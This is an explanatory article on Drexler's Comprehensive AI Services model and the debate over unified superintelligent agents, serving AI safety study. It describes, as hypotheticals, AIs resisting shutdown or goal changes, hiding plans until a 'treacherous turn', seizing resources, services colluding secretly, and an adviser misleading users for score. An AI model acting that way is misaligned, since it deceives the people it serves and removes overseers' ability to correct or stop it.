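# Comprehensive AI Services and the open-agency proposals that followed it

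## Drexler, the Future of Humanity Institute and the picture of superintelligence as a single agent

Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) is a model of how artificial intelligence could exceed human ability in every field without any single system having all of that ability. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler set it out in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University. The model's basic unit is the service, an AI system that performs a defined task, such as translating a document, with limited time and resources. Drexler treats general intelligence as the combined ability of many services, some of which develop new ones.

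Drexler proposed the model as an alternative to the usual picture of superintelligence, a machine that has its own goals and escapes human control. Critics replied that such a machine would outcompete any collection of services. Parts of the idea reappeared in the Open Agency Architecture, which the researcher David "davidad" Dalrymple published in December 2022, and in Drexler's open agency model of 2023.

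### The single agent

The worry about superintelligence began in the 1960s, when the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that a machine better than people at designing machines could design even better ones. He predicted an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Good already wrote of "the machine" in the singular, and said that human safety depended on its being docile. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the worry into a detailed argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which became the reference point for most later writing on the subject. His argument centres on a unified agent, a single system that plans and acts across many domains to pursue its own goals.

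The picture of superintelligence as a single agent rests mainly on two claims that Bostrom had already published in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The first, the orthogonality thesis, holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A system could have that skill without caring about people, and its only final goal might be to calculate the decimals of pi.

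The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will have reason to take many of the same intermediate steps. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares such agents to drivers with different destinations, nearly all of whom need to stop for fuel. Bostrom's list of these steps begins with survival. An agent whose goal lies in the future can usually do more to achieve it if it still exists, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown even if it doesn't value its own existence. It also has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal, because a future version with a different goal would work towards something else. Greater intelligence, better technology, matter and energy help with almost any goal. Bostrom therefore concludes that a machine whose final goal is to calculate the digits of pi would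 have reason, in many situations, to gather resources without limit and to remove people who might get in its way.

Good behaviour early on would prove little about such a machine. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book, Bostrom imagines an AI whose final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. While the AI is weak, it can do that only by being helpful and making money. Once it is capable enough, it can achieve the goal more reliably by implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. An AI that foresaw this could hide its plan until nobody was able to resist. Bostrom calls this switch the "treacherous turn", and it makes the ordinary engineering practice of testing a system and then trusting the results risky.

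### Resisting correction

If the danger is an agent that resists its makers, one remedy is to build an agent that cooperates when they try to correct it, switch it off or change its goals. Researchers call such an agent corrigible. *New paper* (2014), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, announced the first technical treatment of corrigibility, by three MIRI researchers and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute.

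They studied a seemingly easy case, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent acts to get the highest score under a rule called its utility function. It therefore has a reason to keep people away from the button if shutdown scores lower than carrying on with the job, and a reason to get the button pressed if shutdown scores higher. The designers also need any new system that the agent builds to have the same shutdown behaviour, and an agent that is indifferent to the button has no reason to ensure this. The four researchers examined several utility functions and found none that met all their requirements.

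Researchers were still working on the problem more than a decade later. Hudson (2025) observes that it arises during training as well as afterwards, because a system that has only partly learned the intended goal will often achieve its current goal better if it avoids further training. According to Hudson, earlier work had specified no goals that were both corrigible and competitive with non-corrigible ones, and the paper proposes a mathematical transformation of goals intended to produce them. Solving the problem is attractive because, as Nayebi (2026) explains, designers of a corrigible system would only have to keep the ability to intervene, rather than specify all of human value correctly in advance.

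### Where the picture is open to doubt

Some critics accept the picture of a single agent but doubt that it would behave so badly. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that even if power would be useful for many goals, an agent with those goals won't necessarily seek it, because agents usually have several goals and weigh them against each other. Money would serve most of Thorstad's own aims, for example, but he doesn't rob banks. The argument for catastrophe also requires the agent to want enough power to disempower humanity permanently, and an agent that wants some power may not want that much.

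This seems right as a point of logic, but Thorstad's evidence about actual systems is weaker. It includes a conversation in which the language model GPT-4o refused to consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, and gave sound moral reasons. A system's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how it will act during a long task when the shortcut is available.

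Drexler objects to an earlier step in the argument, the assumption that a superintelligent system has to be an agent of this sort at all. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a talk that shares its title with the later report, Drexler (2018) traced that assumption to the history of the field. When AI was rudimentary, theorists had no advanced systems to study, so they started from people, the intelligent actors they knew, and abstracted until they had a perfectly rational agent maximising a utility function. By 2018 they could study real systems, which came out of research and development and performed tasks.

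Drexler then uses Bostrom's own thesis to argue that if any level of intelligence can serve any goal, it can serve a bounded task, meaning one with a stated end, budget and deadline. A system optimised to translate a book quickly and cheaply gains nothing from seizing resources or securing its own survival. Either would waste effort by the standard its developers used to select it.

Bostrom had anticipated part of this reply in a footnote about an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, the agent could use extra resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but the agent would keep checking, and keep acquiring the means to do so, as long as checking had no downside for the agent and no other action scored higher. A small goal is therefore not enough to limit the resources an agent seeks. The limits on time and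 resources have to be part of the task, as they are in Drexler's definition of a service. Neither argument settles the practical question of whether developers can reliably train systems to respect such limits.

Bostrom's most alarming cases involve a superintelligence with no serious rivals, and he acknowledges that competition with agents of similar power complicates the reasoning in ways that nobody fully understands. Drexler expected such competition to be normal. In the 2018 talk, he argued that taking over the world would include overthrowing the government of China, probably on the first attempt, despite Chinese surveillance and Chinese AI of unknown strength, and that an intelligent planner would advise against it. He still thought the scenario worth some worry, but was more afraid of what people would do with the new capabilities. The report also concedes that organisations or AI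 agents that use AI services might eagerly pursue power even if the services themselves do not.

### Factories instead of replicators

Drexler, born in 1955, was already well known for writing about molecular nanotechnology, the idea of building things atom by atom with machines the size of molecules. His book *Engines of Creation* (1986) brought the idea to a wide public. It described "replicating assemblers", which could make useful products and also more assemblers, and introduced the term "grey goo" for what might result if such replicators ran out of control.

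Drexler's interest in AI is nearly as old. *Engines of Creation* has a chapter on thinking machines, and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky chaired Drexler's doctoral committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The two discussed AI safety around 1990, and Minsky told Drexler to write the ideas up. In the 2018 talk, Drexler described the delay that followed as "decades of procrastination".

Further study had meanwhile shown the replicating assemblers to be needlessly complex and inefficient, as Drexler (2006) recalls in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, the anniversary edition of the book. *Nanosystems*, a technical book of 1992, replaced them with desktop-sized factories in which fixed machinery assembles products from chemical feedstock. Drexler estimated that a ten-kilogram factory could make ten kilograms of goods in hours or less, which could include the parts of another factory. Drexler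 and Chris Phoenix made the safety case in a 2004 paper. According to its abstract, reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler calms fears of runaway replicators*, such machinery need not be able to move about, live off natural resources or mutate. Runaway replicators remained possible under the laws of physics, but there was no good reason to build them. Systems that did not replicate were simpler and more efficient, as Drexler (2004) told newspaper readers in *You have been 'grey gooed'*.

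Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had discussed the services model with Drexler for some months, remarks in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that the factories are to the self-replicating machines much as AI services are to a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. Ngo doesn't develop the parallel, but a replicator contains its own factory much as a self-improving agent contains its own research laboratory. In both cases, Drexler separates the product from the system that makes it. Drexler says in the report that a translation system doesn't need to contain the apparatus for developing AI, just as a laptop from a nanofactory doesn't need to contain a nanofactory. Neither approach involves a single object that can copy or improve itself wherever it happens to be, but progress can still be very fast because the factory can make better factories and the development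 services can make better development services.

The parallel does not lend much support to the AI argument. Nobody had built a nanofactory when Ngo wrote, so the earlier case could show where Drexler's habits of thought came from but not that they led to correct predictions. The parallel also rests on a claim about efficiency that has to be argued separately for AI. Replicators looked unattractive because factories would do the same job better. Ngo was not convinced that services would do the same job better than a unified agent, and most of the later dispute is about that comparison. Even if Drexler is right about it, someone could still choose to build a dangerous machine that was unnecessary.

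### How the report appeared

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study what he called "big-picture questions", with a seed grant that could pay a few people for three years. In Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, he recalls that recruits had to be willing to work where no clear method existed yet. The technical reports in the institute's list of *Archived Papers* deal with biological security, moral uncertainty, happiness and the forecasting of existential risk. Oxford closed the institute in April 2024, and Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, calls its final report an epitaph.

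Drexler worked across the hall from Bostrom, and the single-agent picture and its main alternative came out of the same small institute. Drexler's report was partly a response to that picture, and some sections address Bostrom's 2014 book directly. He wrote it as a series of Google Docs, which he circulated between December 2016 and November 2018, mostly in response to ongoing arguments among AI safety researchers. This is why the report has an unusual form, with forty loosely connected sections whose titles are full sentences, so that a reader can follow the argument from the table of contents.

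Drexler had presented the argument at the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind before giving it to a general audience at an effective altruism conference in London in 2018. He presented a shorter version to AI researchers at a workshop in Puerto Rico on 3 January 2019. The slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), compare the two models. In the single-agent model, an AI system's default goals are resources and autonomy, and stronger optimisation makes it more powerful and more general. In the services model, its default goal is to complete the task, and stronger optimisation makes it more focused. The slides describe the framework as "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive", so Drexler was both forecasting how AI would develop and recommending that people keep it that way. The full text was published in January 2019 as Technical Report 2019-1.

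### The arrival of language models

In February 2019, a month later, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model. Language models are neural networks that learn to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a huge quantity of text. Predicting the next word well in a French sentence or a chemistry lesson requires some grasp of French or chemistry, so a model trained on enough text picks up many abilities that nobody specified individually. GPT-2 could summarise and translate a little, mostly badly, though its developers had trained it to do neither. Its successors, trained with far more computation and data, did both well and could also write working software. They are usually called large language models.

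A foundation model, the more general category, is a large model that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. It may handle images or sound as well as text. Developers can also place such a model inside a program that lets it use tools and take a series of actions towards a goal. The resulting system is an agent in at least a modest sense.

Foundation models don't fit neatly into either picture. Drexler's examples in 2018 were mostly separate systems for separate jobs, such as playing Go, recognising faces or designing neural networks, whereas one foundation model can do the work of thousands of services. But his favourite example of a safe service was a translator that knows everything about history, chemistry and human motives and uses that knowledge only to translate. A language model looks rather like this translator when it answers a single request, but less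 so when it runs for days with access to a company's computers. Which parts of the services idea survived the shift to foundation models, in what form, and why?

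## How separate AI services could add up to general intelligence

The services model starts from the work of making AI systems, which includes thinking of a training method, writing the code, collecting data, choosing settings, running tests and fixing what goes wrong. In the 2019 report, Drexler treats these as technical tasks that AI can take over one at a time. He argues that this would eventually produce general intelligence without anyone having to build a unified agent.

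### From automated research to general intelligence

The core of the argument, in section I.3, is that if AI keeps advancing, it will become possible to automate and speed up every human task, bit by bit. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks, so it will become possible to automate and speed up AI research as well.

By 2018, reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score, had already produced neural-network designs that outperformed human ones. In the 2018 talk, Drexler recalled a senior person at DeepMind telling him that choosing a network's settings would require human judgement. A DeepMind paper then described software that chose them better than people did.

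The argument assumes that what holds for each task holds for all of them together. In section 1.5, Drexler reasons that if AI can take over any given set of human tasks, it can in the limit take over all of AI research. That is plausible, but it leaves open how long the last tasks will take to automate. He expected human insight to remain necessary for some time, both for fundamental innovations and for choosing what the automated searches should cover.

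The work still done by people limits how much automation can speed up research. If machines did nine-tenths of the research instantly and people did the remaining tenth at the old pace, research would go ten times as fast, and better machines would not make it any faster. Drexler's claim in section 10.5, that progress per unit of human effort could rise without obvious bound, therefore holds only if the human share keeps shrinking towards zero and experiments don't take up all the time saved.

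This process improves a shared stock of methods, tools and components. One program proposes a network design, another trains it, a third measures the result, and none rewrites itself. This would be the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good described, but without the single machine he imagined. Drexler adds in section 1 that putting the whole process inside one agent would not simplify it. The agent would still have to do the same research tasks, and its builders would also have to integrate them tightly and make the whole system autonomous.

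Drexler argues in Section 24 that people can oversee this process without slowing it down. People who participate in the research loop can slow it, but those who set objectives, judge results or monitor for danger can work outside it. He also separates basic research, which produces algorithms and tools, from applications, which act on the world and need much closer human involvement. Basic research could then run at machine speed. This assumes that the people outside the loop can understand its results quickly enough to intervene.

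In section 3.3, Drexler defines general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. If the development services can build whatever service a client asks for, the collection is general by this definition, and no single service needs every competence. Companies already work somewhat like this, since a manufacturer can design an airliner that no employee could design alone.

Section 39 proposes a way for requests to find the right service. A computer can represent each task and each service as a long list of numbers, which act as coordinates in a space where similar items are close together. Each service covers a region of this space. Requests that fall within a covered region get an immediate answer, while others go to a slower system that can train a new service or, if that fails, to research services that look for new designs and training methods. The combined system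 is therefore general, but slower the first time anyone asks for something new. Searching such a space was already practical, since one algorithm could find a hundred near neighbours among more than ten million positions in milliseconds.

Finding a suitable service is easier than working out how to split a difficult job among twenty of them. The model depends on the assumption that most large jobs divide into parts that can be done mostly independently. As evidence, Drexler notes in section 38 that organic chemists and financial managers can train and work separately because their fields barely overlap. He also cites a translation network in which thousands of small "expert" networks came to specialise in different aspects of text without instruction. The translation example is weaker than it looks, because those experts developed within one network and were not separate products that an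 engineer could test and reuse.

The claim that comprehensive AI services would add up to general intelligence is close to true by definition. According to a slogan in the slides for the 2019 workshop, the C in CAIS does the work of the G in AGI, or artificial general intelligence, and Drexler means this literally. If a critic names a useful service that the collection lacks, Drexler can answer that a comprehensive collection would include it. A critic can still argue that building some services this way would be infeasible, or that a unified agent would do the work better or more cheaply.

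### Building, learning and acting

The argument depends on separating things that go together in people, such as learning a task and performing it. A self-driving car, for example, can get its skills from a development centre that collects data from the whole fleet. Drexler calculates in section 16 that a fleet of *N* cars gathers a given amount of experience in 1/*N* of the time one car would need, at 1/*N* of the training cost per car. The centre can also test a new version before releasing it. A car that modified itself on the road would lose these benefits, so engineers have commercial reasons to separate development from deployment.

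Learning and performing are also separable. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses people in all intellectual activities, and Bostrom later gave a similar definition. Section 2 of *Reframing Superintelligence* objects that such definitions blur two meanings of "intelligent". A child is intelligent because she learns quickly, and an expert because she can already solve hard problems. If a drug stopped the expert from forming new long-term memories, she would still be an expert. Developers can similarly release a fixed version of a system that no longer learns but can still do its task. A system trained by reinforcement learning doesn't need the reward after training ends.

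A fixed version of an AI system is easier to control because it starts each job in the state that testers examined. This helps most with short jobs, because during a long one the system can accumulate notes and plans even if its underlying network never changes.

What a system knows is also separate from what it can do with that knowledge, as Drexler's translator shows. Section 21 adds that nobody had to define translation formally. The training examples, the scoring rule and the limits on computing together define the task. This matters because a formal statement of everything people want is notoriously hard to write. However, examples give less guidance about situations unlike any of them.

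The model also includes agents. In the 2018 talk, Drexler was willing to call a system an agent if it is best understood as pursuing goals, plans to some extent and interacts with the world. Self-driving cars qualify, and he wanted many such services. In section 10 of the report, he claims that agents are useful products of AI development but that the development process does not need them.

### Why a bounded task gives no reason to seek power

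A goal can be dangerous even if its subject is narrow. In about 1990, Marvin Minsky pointed out to Drexler that a machine told to play the best possible game of chess could pursue that goal by turning all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. Section 19 attributes the danger to the goal's open-ended time horizon and lack of a budget. Drexler's translator has a bounded task, with a deadline and a budget, so extra resources or its own survival would not help it do the task.

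Section 8 turns this into advice about training. Drexler writes that well-optimised components will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". Suppose developers score a system on the quality of its result, minus penalties for the time and computing it uses and for side effects that people would care about. Planning to acquire more computers then lowers the score, unless it improves this result before the deadline by enough to outweigh the penalties. Further optimisation makes the system use fewer resources and become more specialised, much as improving a racing car makes it worse at carrying passengers.

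The same reasoning applies one level up. Designing a translation system within a week on a fixed set of computers is also a bounded task, and so is designing the system that does the designing. No level requires a system with an open-ended goal.

Drexler accepts that the collection of services as a whole will still drift towards some of the results on Bostrom's list. Useful software survives because people keep using it. Security services protect it from tampering, and competition improves the technology. He calls these drifts "tropisms", after the way plants grow towards light, and compares them to economic trends, which can be strong even though nobody planned them.

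The argument has two weak points. First, it assumes that developers want the limits and include them in the score, which someone who wants as much money as possible may not do. Second, it assumes that training produces a system that pursues the scored task, rather than one that only does well on it during training. Drexler expects the pressure for efficiency to remove unneeded abilities, and says in section 9.3 that skills far from a system's task will be "reliably absent". That is reasonable for theorem-proving in a vision system, but less convincing for planning and persuasion, which help with so many tasks that efficient training might well preserve them. General-purpose language models have since made the claim harder to apply.

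### Why rational parts need not make a rational whole

Even if every service is harmless, the collection might behave like one powerful agent. AI safety researchers had often assumed that a group of very intelligent, rational systems would do so. Their idea of rationality comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved that if an agent's choices between uncertain prospects meet a few consistency conditions, such as never preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, the agent chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function.

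In section 6, Drexler shows that the theorem implies little about a single service. A system that does nothing meets the conditions, and so does one that acts only once, because neither can make inconsistent choices. The theorem doesn't require the utility function to concern the future of the world, and it doesn't imply that a group of rational agents is itself rational.

Game theory supplies simple counterexamples. Suppose two services share a computer, and each can either keep to its share or take extra capacity. If both keep to their shares, each scores 3. If both take extra, the delays reduce each score to 1. If only one takes extra, it scores 5 and the other scores 0. Each service scores more by taking extra, whatever the other does, so both take extra and score 1. A single agent that controlled both services and wanted both scores to be high would never choose that result, because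 it could get 3 for each.

Drexler regards some conflict between services as an advantage. A client can have one system propose a plan and another look for faults in the plan, and can consult either separately. Treating the two as one agent would hide that option.

This refutes the claim that a collection of rational services must act as a single agent, but a particular collection still might. In section 13.3, Drexler says that a complete set of services would include one that coordinates the others behind a seamless interface, so that the whole behaves much as people had hoped a well-aligned unified agent would. The more tightly such a coordinator directs the other services towards one client's goal, the less the structural argument helps. The services might also secretly cooperate, though Drexler thinks designers can prevent this.

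### A drug from request to delivery

Curing cancer is a common example of a dangerous instruction. Section 28 quotes a paper by Nate Soares of MIRI about a superintelligent system with that one goal. Soares notes that the instruction does not rule out stealing resources or kidnapping people for experiments. Drexler replies that developing a treatment involves many different tasks, and that nobody has a good reason to give them all to one system. He doesn't follow a single drug through the whole process, but the stages in sections 23, 26 and 28 fit together as follows.

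A research group asks for a drug that slows the growth of a certain tumour. A conversational service collects details about which patients the drug is for, what side effects would be acceptable and what the budget is. Another service turns the answers into a technical specification, with a biological target and limits on toxicity. A third, trained on news, law, fiction and other records of human opinion, predicts what people would approve or object to and points out requirements the group forgot. People set the task, because the group corrects the specification before accepting it.

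Suppose no existing service can predict how well a molecule will bind to a particular target. A development service then builds one. It collects data, trains a model, checks its predictions against molecules with known behaviour and releases a fixed version. A design service uses this predictor to generate, simulate and score candidate molecules, and discards most of them. Other services check the remaining molecules for dangers that the design service missed.

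The new software is tested before anyone relies on it, and its developers continue to monitor it afterwards. The drug goes through experiments in particular laboratories with fixed budgets and equipment, and then through trials in patients. People decide whether to fund those trials, regulators decide whether to allow the drug, and doctors and patients decide whether to use it. Drexler points out that the law already requires much of this oversight, and that it is part of the job rather than an obstacle to it.

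The research group also chooses between candidates. One may shrink tumours more while another is easier to tolerate, and the design service doesn't need a formula for human welfare to present both. But it might present them unfairly, and Section 25 explains how the scoring rule affects this. Suppose a candidate is worth 10 units of benefit if the group adopts it, and an honest summary gives it a 50 per cent chance of adoption. An adviser scored on the benefit that actually results has an expected score of 5 with the honest summary and 9 with a misleading one that raises the chance to 90 per cent, so it has a reason to mislead. If the developers instead score the adviser on how good the result would be *given* that the group adopts the candidate, the score is 10 in both cases and the adviser gains nothing by misleading the group.

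The second rule is hard to apply because developers can observe results only for advice that somebody followed. They need trustworthy predictions for the rest. The group also depends on other services to check what it can't check itself. People make the final choice in this example, but much of its value depends on how good the options and assessments are.

### The dangers that the report concedes

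Drexler writes in the title of section 14 that the services model "brings ample risks". The most obvious is misuse, since people who want to do harm can request services too. In section 18.9, he describes a system with full access to the internet, trained by reinforcement to maximise the flow of money into certain accounts. Such a system might bet that a share price will fall and then crash a power grid to make it happen. This could happen without any malice towards the public if the objective is open-ended and the owner fails to limit it.

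Other harmful services would do exactly what their makers wanted. XiaoIce, a chatbot that Drexler discusses in section 7.7, was trained partly to form supportive emotional relationships with people and to keep conversations going as long as possible. Its task was bounded in the technical sense, but the result could still be bad for the user. Similarly, if developers compete by attracting users, systems that give appealing advice may displace systems that give good advice, whatever scoring rule a more careful developer would have chosen.

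Drexler also warns that services which interact closely may together develop agent-like behaviour that nobody designed (section 14.8), and he notes that evolution produced powerful agents from much simpler ancestors (section 6.9). He expects developers to meet small failures of this kind before large ones and to learn from them. He wants researchers to keep studying agents so they can recognise agent-like behaviour when it appears.

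Finally, people could use the services to build a unified agent on purpose. Building one is itself a service that a collection able to supply any service could provide, and Drexler acknowledges in section 12.10 that this makes such agents easier to build. He hopes that people would by then have equally capable services for security and advice. In *“Reframing Superintelligence” + LLMs + 4 years*, his 2023 review of the report, he wrote that dangerous superintelligent agents could emerge fairly easily, and perhaps unavoidably, in the world the model anticipates. He meant the services model to add to existing worries about agents, not to replace them.

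### Forecast and recommendation

The report describes AI in 2018, when developers were automating parts of their own work and selling systems that performed particular tasks. It also forecasts that this pattern will continue up to the level of superintelligence, and that broad services will arrive before unified agents of comparable ability. In section 27, Drexler also expects people to hand over decisions where speed is critical, as in missile defence, but to keep strategic choices, because a system that can make an excellent decision can also offer excellent options, and leaders don't like giving up power.

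Drexler recommends that developers deliberately keep to this pattern. Section 36 proposes interim guidelines based on what good engineers already do: build systems from distinct parts, test them on defined tasks, and study a family of designs well enough to know how it tends to fail. He also wants more research on predicting human approval. He chose guidelines that would add little work, since developers are more likely to adopt safety measures that don't slow them down.

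Drexler's forecasts and recommendations are easy to confuse, partly because of a phrase that recurs in the report. In section 29.3, he writes that broad services "will (or readily could)" come before superintelligent agents. "Will" is a prediction about what developers are going to do, while "readily could" means only that they have the option. Most of his technical arguments, including the one about bounded tasks, support the claim that developers have the option. For the prediction, he relies on incentives. He argues in section 12 that unified agents offer no compelling practical value, but ends the section by predicting that people will probably build them anyway unless someone actively prevents it, because so many people want to.

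## Whether unified agents would outcompete collections of services

The first reviewers of Drexler's report mostly accepted that AI services would take over much of the work humans do. Ngo expected services to replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system. But the reviewers doubted that this arrangement would last. A unified agent might do the same work better, faster or more cheaply, which would give its owner an advantage over everyone who kept using services.

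### Ngo's dilemma

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo objects that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak services are easier to make safe but hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

A single service that could run a whole drug development programme would have to plan for years, understand biology and law, and deal with people, so its developers would face most of the problems of a unified agent. If they divide the programme among hundreds of simple services instead, something has to split up the work and carry information between the parts, and each division can lose information that matters later. Drexler's proposal depends on a middle range in which services are simple enough to control and capable enough to combine. Ngo gives several reasons to doubt that such a range exists, but he doesn't rule it out.

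One argument for unified agents is that many complex tasks don't divide neatly. Ngo's example was the essay he was writing. He had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had formed through reading and conversation and kept revising as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service would hold that understanding and pass it to another that did the writing. Drexler answers, as with AI research, that a single network would still have to do the same tasks, and its developers would find them harder to inspect.

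This doesn't fully answer Ngo, who accepts that a general intelligence might consist of modules. He objects to requiring that people specify, or at least understand, what each module does and what passes between modules. Results in machine learning supported his objection, since networks that learned a whole task, from raw input to final output, were already beating systems that engineers had assembled from stages they had designed. People don't know how the best cognitive structures work, so developers who use only structures they understand are at a disadvantage. But without that restriction, the word "service" means very little. Ngo points out that each lobe of the human brain would then count as a service, and the combination would be unsafe in all the standard ways.

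Drexler allows any amount of learning inside a service, including training the whole service as one opaque network, as long as its task is known. The two therefore disagree about how much performance a system loses at the boundaries between services, which researchers can measure.

Ngo also argued that people use the same memory, language and reasoning for almost everything they do. If legal, medical and engineering services all need these faculties, it is cheaper to build them once, and cheaper still if the resulting system can learn new tasks as quickly as a person does. Ngo says the developers would then have built the general system that everyone was worried about. Foundation models, which Drexler had not foreseen, proved Ngo largely right about shared faculties. Drexler replied in his 2023 review that general ability makes focused roles easier to fill. He has a point, because two jobs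 can use the same underlying model without sharing a memory or a goal, but a developer could still connect them.

In a January 2019 summary of the report, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah judged services more likely than any single alternative, because they required only that existing trends continue, but not more likely than all the alternatives combined. If researchers found a single learning method that worked for everything, he expected somebody to use it to build a unified agent, because the agent could earn large profits that services had not already captured. By the same reasoning, an agent that arrived after services had taken over most valuable work would offer much less profit.

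### From tool to agent

"Tool AI" is an older name for a system that gives people information or advice and leaves the acting to them. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on technology and statistics, argued in a 2016 essay that tools tend to give way to agents as their owners try to improve them. An agent doesn't have to wait for a person to approve each step, which is worth a lot of money in a business such as trading. It may also become more intelligent, because it can learn and think better by choosing which data to collect and how to use its computing time. An owner who insists on a tool may therefore get worse advice as well as slower action.

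The blogger Scott Alexander raised a similar doubt in *Book Review* (2019), which was otherwise sympathetic to Drexler. He wondered whether systems that decide what to look at, which books to read and whose advice to seek, as people do, would eventually outperform systems that don't. He also thought that training a broad reasoner in simulated worlds might produce agents more readily than services, because the process resembles evolution, and that the designers might not notice. Some tasks, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack, seem to need a broad reasoner because there are few past cases to learn from. Alexander reports that Drexler agreed such work might need a system with a fairly complete model of the world and the ability to learn as it went, but denied that the system would have to be an agent.

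Branwen's argument gives good reason to expect systems that make many choices for themselves, but less reason to expect systems with open-ended goals. Choosing the next experiment can be a bounded task, and Drexler's development services would do it constantly. The argument casts more doubt on the hope that people will remain the ones who act.

Ngo expected competition to remove human decision-makers. If a chief executive can't improve on the strategic advice of one AI system or on the way another carries it out, the company has no reason to keep the executive. Its owners might then merge the services into one system that makes decisions and acts on them, and give it a goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. Seven years later, Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent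 systems* (2026) made much the same forecast about institutions. It predicts that some will become hybrids of people and AI, while those in which agents outcompete people on speed or cost will become agent-only.

Even without such a merger, the services need a coordinator, which Ngo calls the overseer. A translator doesn't need long-term plans, but an overseer that handles unfamiliar jobs needs a broad understanding of the world, and its training would have to include episodes long enough to carry out a complex plan from start to finish. If it acquired a goal of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue that goal. Ngo guessed that Drexler would divide the overseer into bounded services too, but then the same dilemma applies to the overseer's parts. The dilemma is probably worse in their case, because a complete view of the work helps most with coordination.

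### Soares's objection

Nate Soares of MIRI made a more pessimistic version of the argument in 2022. He expected that developers who split an AI system into services would either fail to capture the heart of intelligence, so that the services didn't matter, or end up with one component general enough to contain the whole alignment problem. The alignment problem is how to get a capable system to pursue what its makers intend. While Ngo mainly worried that divided systems would be outcompeted, Soares thought that dividing them would leave the hardest part of the work undone.

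Dalrymple conceded much of this objection when people raised it in December 2022. He agreed that the engineering component of his Open Agency Architecture would have "enough AGI", and said that formal specifications and mathematical checks would direct it towards the intended objective. He also accepted that he was bypassing the central problem, if that problem was how to build a system to which humanity could happily defer forever. He called his plan a compromise made necessary by short timelines and slow theoretical progress.

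A critic in the same discussion defined the central problem more modestly, as building a system that gains understanding its developers don't already have and uses it for some impressive real-world task without killing them. A plan that depends on superhuman engineering still has to solve that problem. Dalrymple answered that the scientific part of his plan would mostly consolidate existing knowledge, and that the superhuman ingenuity would go into engineering, where people could check each design against the formalised science.

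Drexler rejected Soares's assumption that dividing a system means limiting the intelligence of its parts. He cited his separate argument that developers can easily arrange conditions that make secret cooperation among AI systems fragile, however intelligent the systems are. Under those conditions, a brilliant component could not carry out a harmful plan alone, because other systems with no stake in it would examine the plan.

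Dalrymple's reply relies on the checks being sound and Drexler's on the critics being independent, but neither makes the powerful component itself trustworthy. Soares is right that division doesn't remove the difficulty, but he hasn't shown that the difficulty has to stay in its original form. Checking a bridge design, for example, is a different problem from making sure that the designer has good motives, and often an easier one.

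### More capable, cheaper, or simply built anyway

The critics' arguments combine three claims that need different evidence. Agents might be able to do things that no collection of services can. They might only be cheaper or faster at the same things. Or people might build them out of ambition or curiosity, whether or not they have any advantage.

The argument that a world of services is unstable requires unified agents to be more capable, or cheaper and faster, by enough to outweigh what their owners give up, such as the ability to test each part and replace one that fails. The prediction that somebody will build an agent anyway doesn't establish instability, because other people could keep using services. One badly designed agent could still cause a catastrophe, but it would need a large advantage in capability to overcome all the services that other people were using to detect and resist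 it.

Alexander thought services were less effective than the agents Bostrom had described, so there would eventually be pressure to build such agents. He admitted that he didn't understand why Drexler disagreed. Drexler disagreed because he denied that agents had this advantage, and in 2023 he still knew of no persuasive argument that they did. Ngo thought agents would eventually overtake services because agents would have a more efficient internal structure and would work harder to improve themselves. He didn't expect international restraint to prevent this.

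A reader of the 2023 review pointed out that Drexler's argument concerns value to the economy as a whole. A person who wants money might still pay a great deal for an agent that earns it with almost no supervision, even if services could do all the productive work just as well, because the agent would save its owner's attention.

### What it costs to divide a job

Suppose a job passes through ten handoffs between services, and each handoff succeeds 98 per cent of the time. If failures are independent and any one of them ruins the job, the chance of success is about 82 per cent (0.98^10). With a hundred handoffs, it falls to about 13 per cent.

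If a check after each handoff catches nine failures in ten and sends the work back for one more attempt, a handoff fails only when the check misses the first failure or the second attempt also fails. The chance of this is 0.02 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02), or about 0.24 per cent. Ten handoffs then all succeed about 98 per cent of the time, and a hundred all succeed 79 per cent of the time. If the check catches only half of the failures, ten handoffs all succeed 90 per cent of the time. Checks therefore help a great deal if they catch most failures and don't miss the same mistakes that the services make. They also take time and money at every step.

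The calculation leaves out the mistakes that a single agent would make. Language models tend to become less reliable as the text they have to keep track of grows, and an agent that does the whole job accumulates a lot of text. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) compares this loss with the loss from handoffs, using the example of an agent that reconciles a ledger one transaction at a time. Under the plausible figures chosen for the example, a fresh agent fails on about 1 per cent of transactions, while an agent working through the whole ledger fails on 5 per cent by the 22nd transaction and 19 per cent by the hundredth. The loss from each handoff is about 2 per cent, as in the calculation above.

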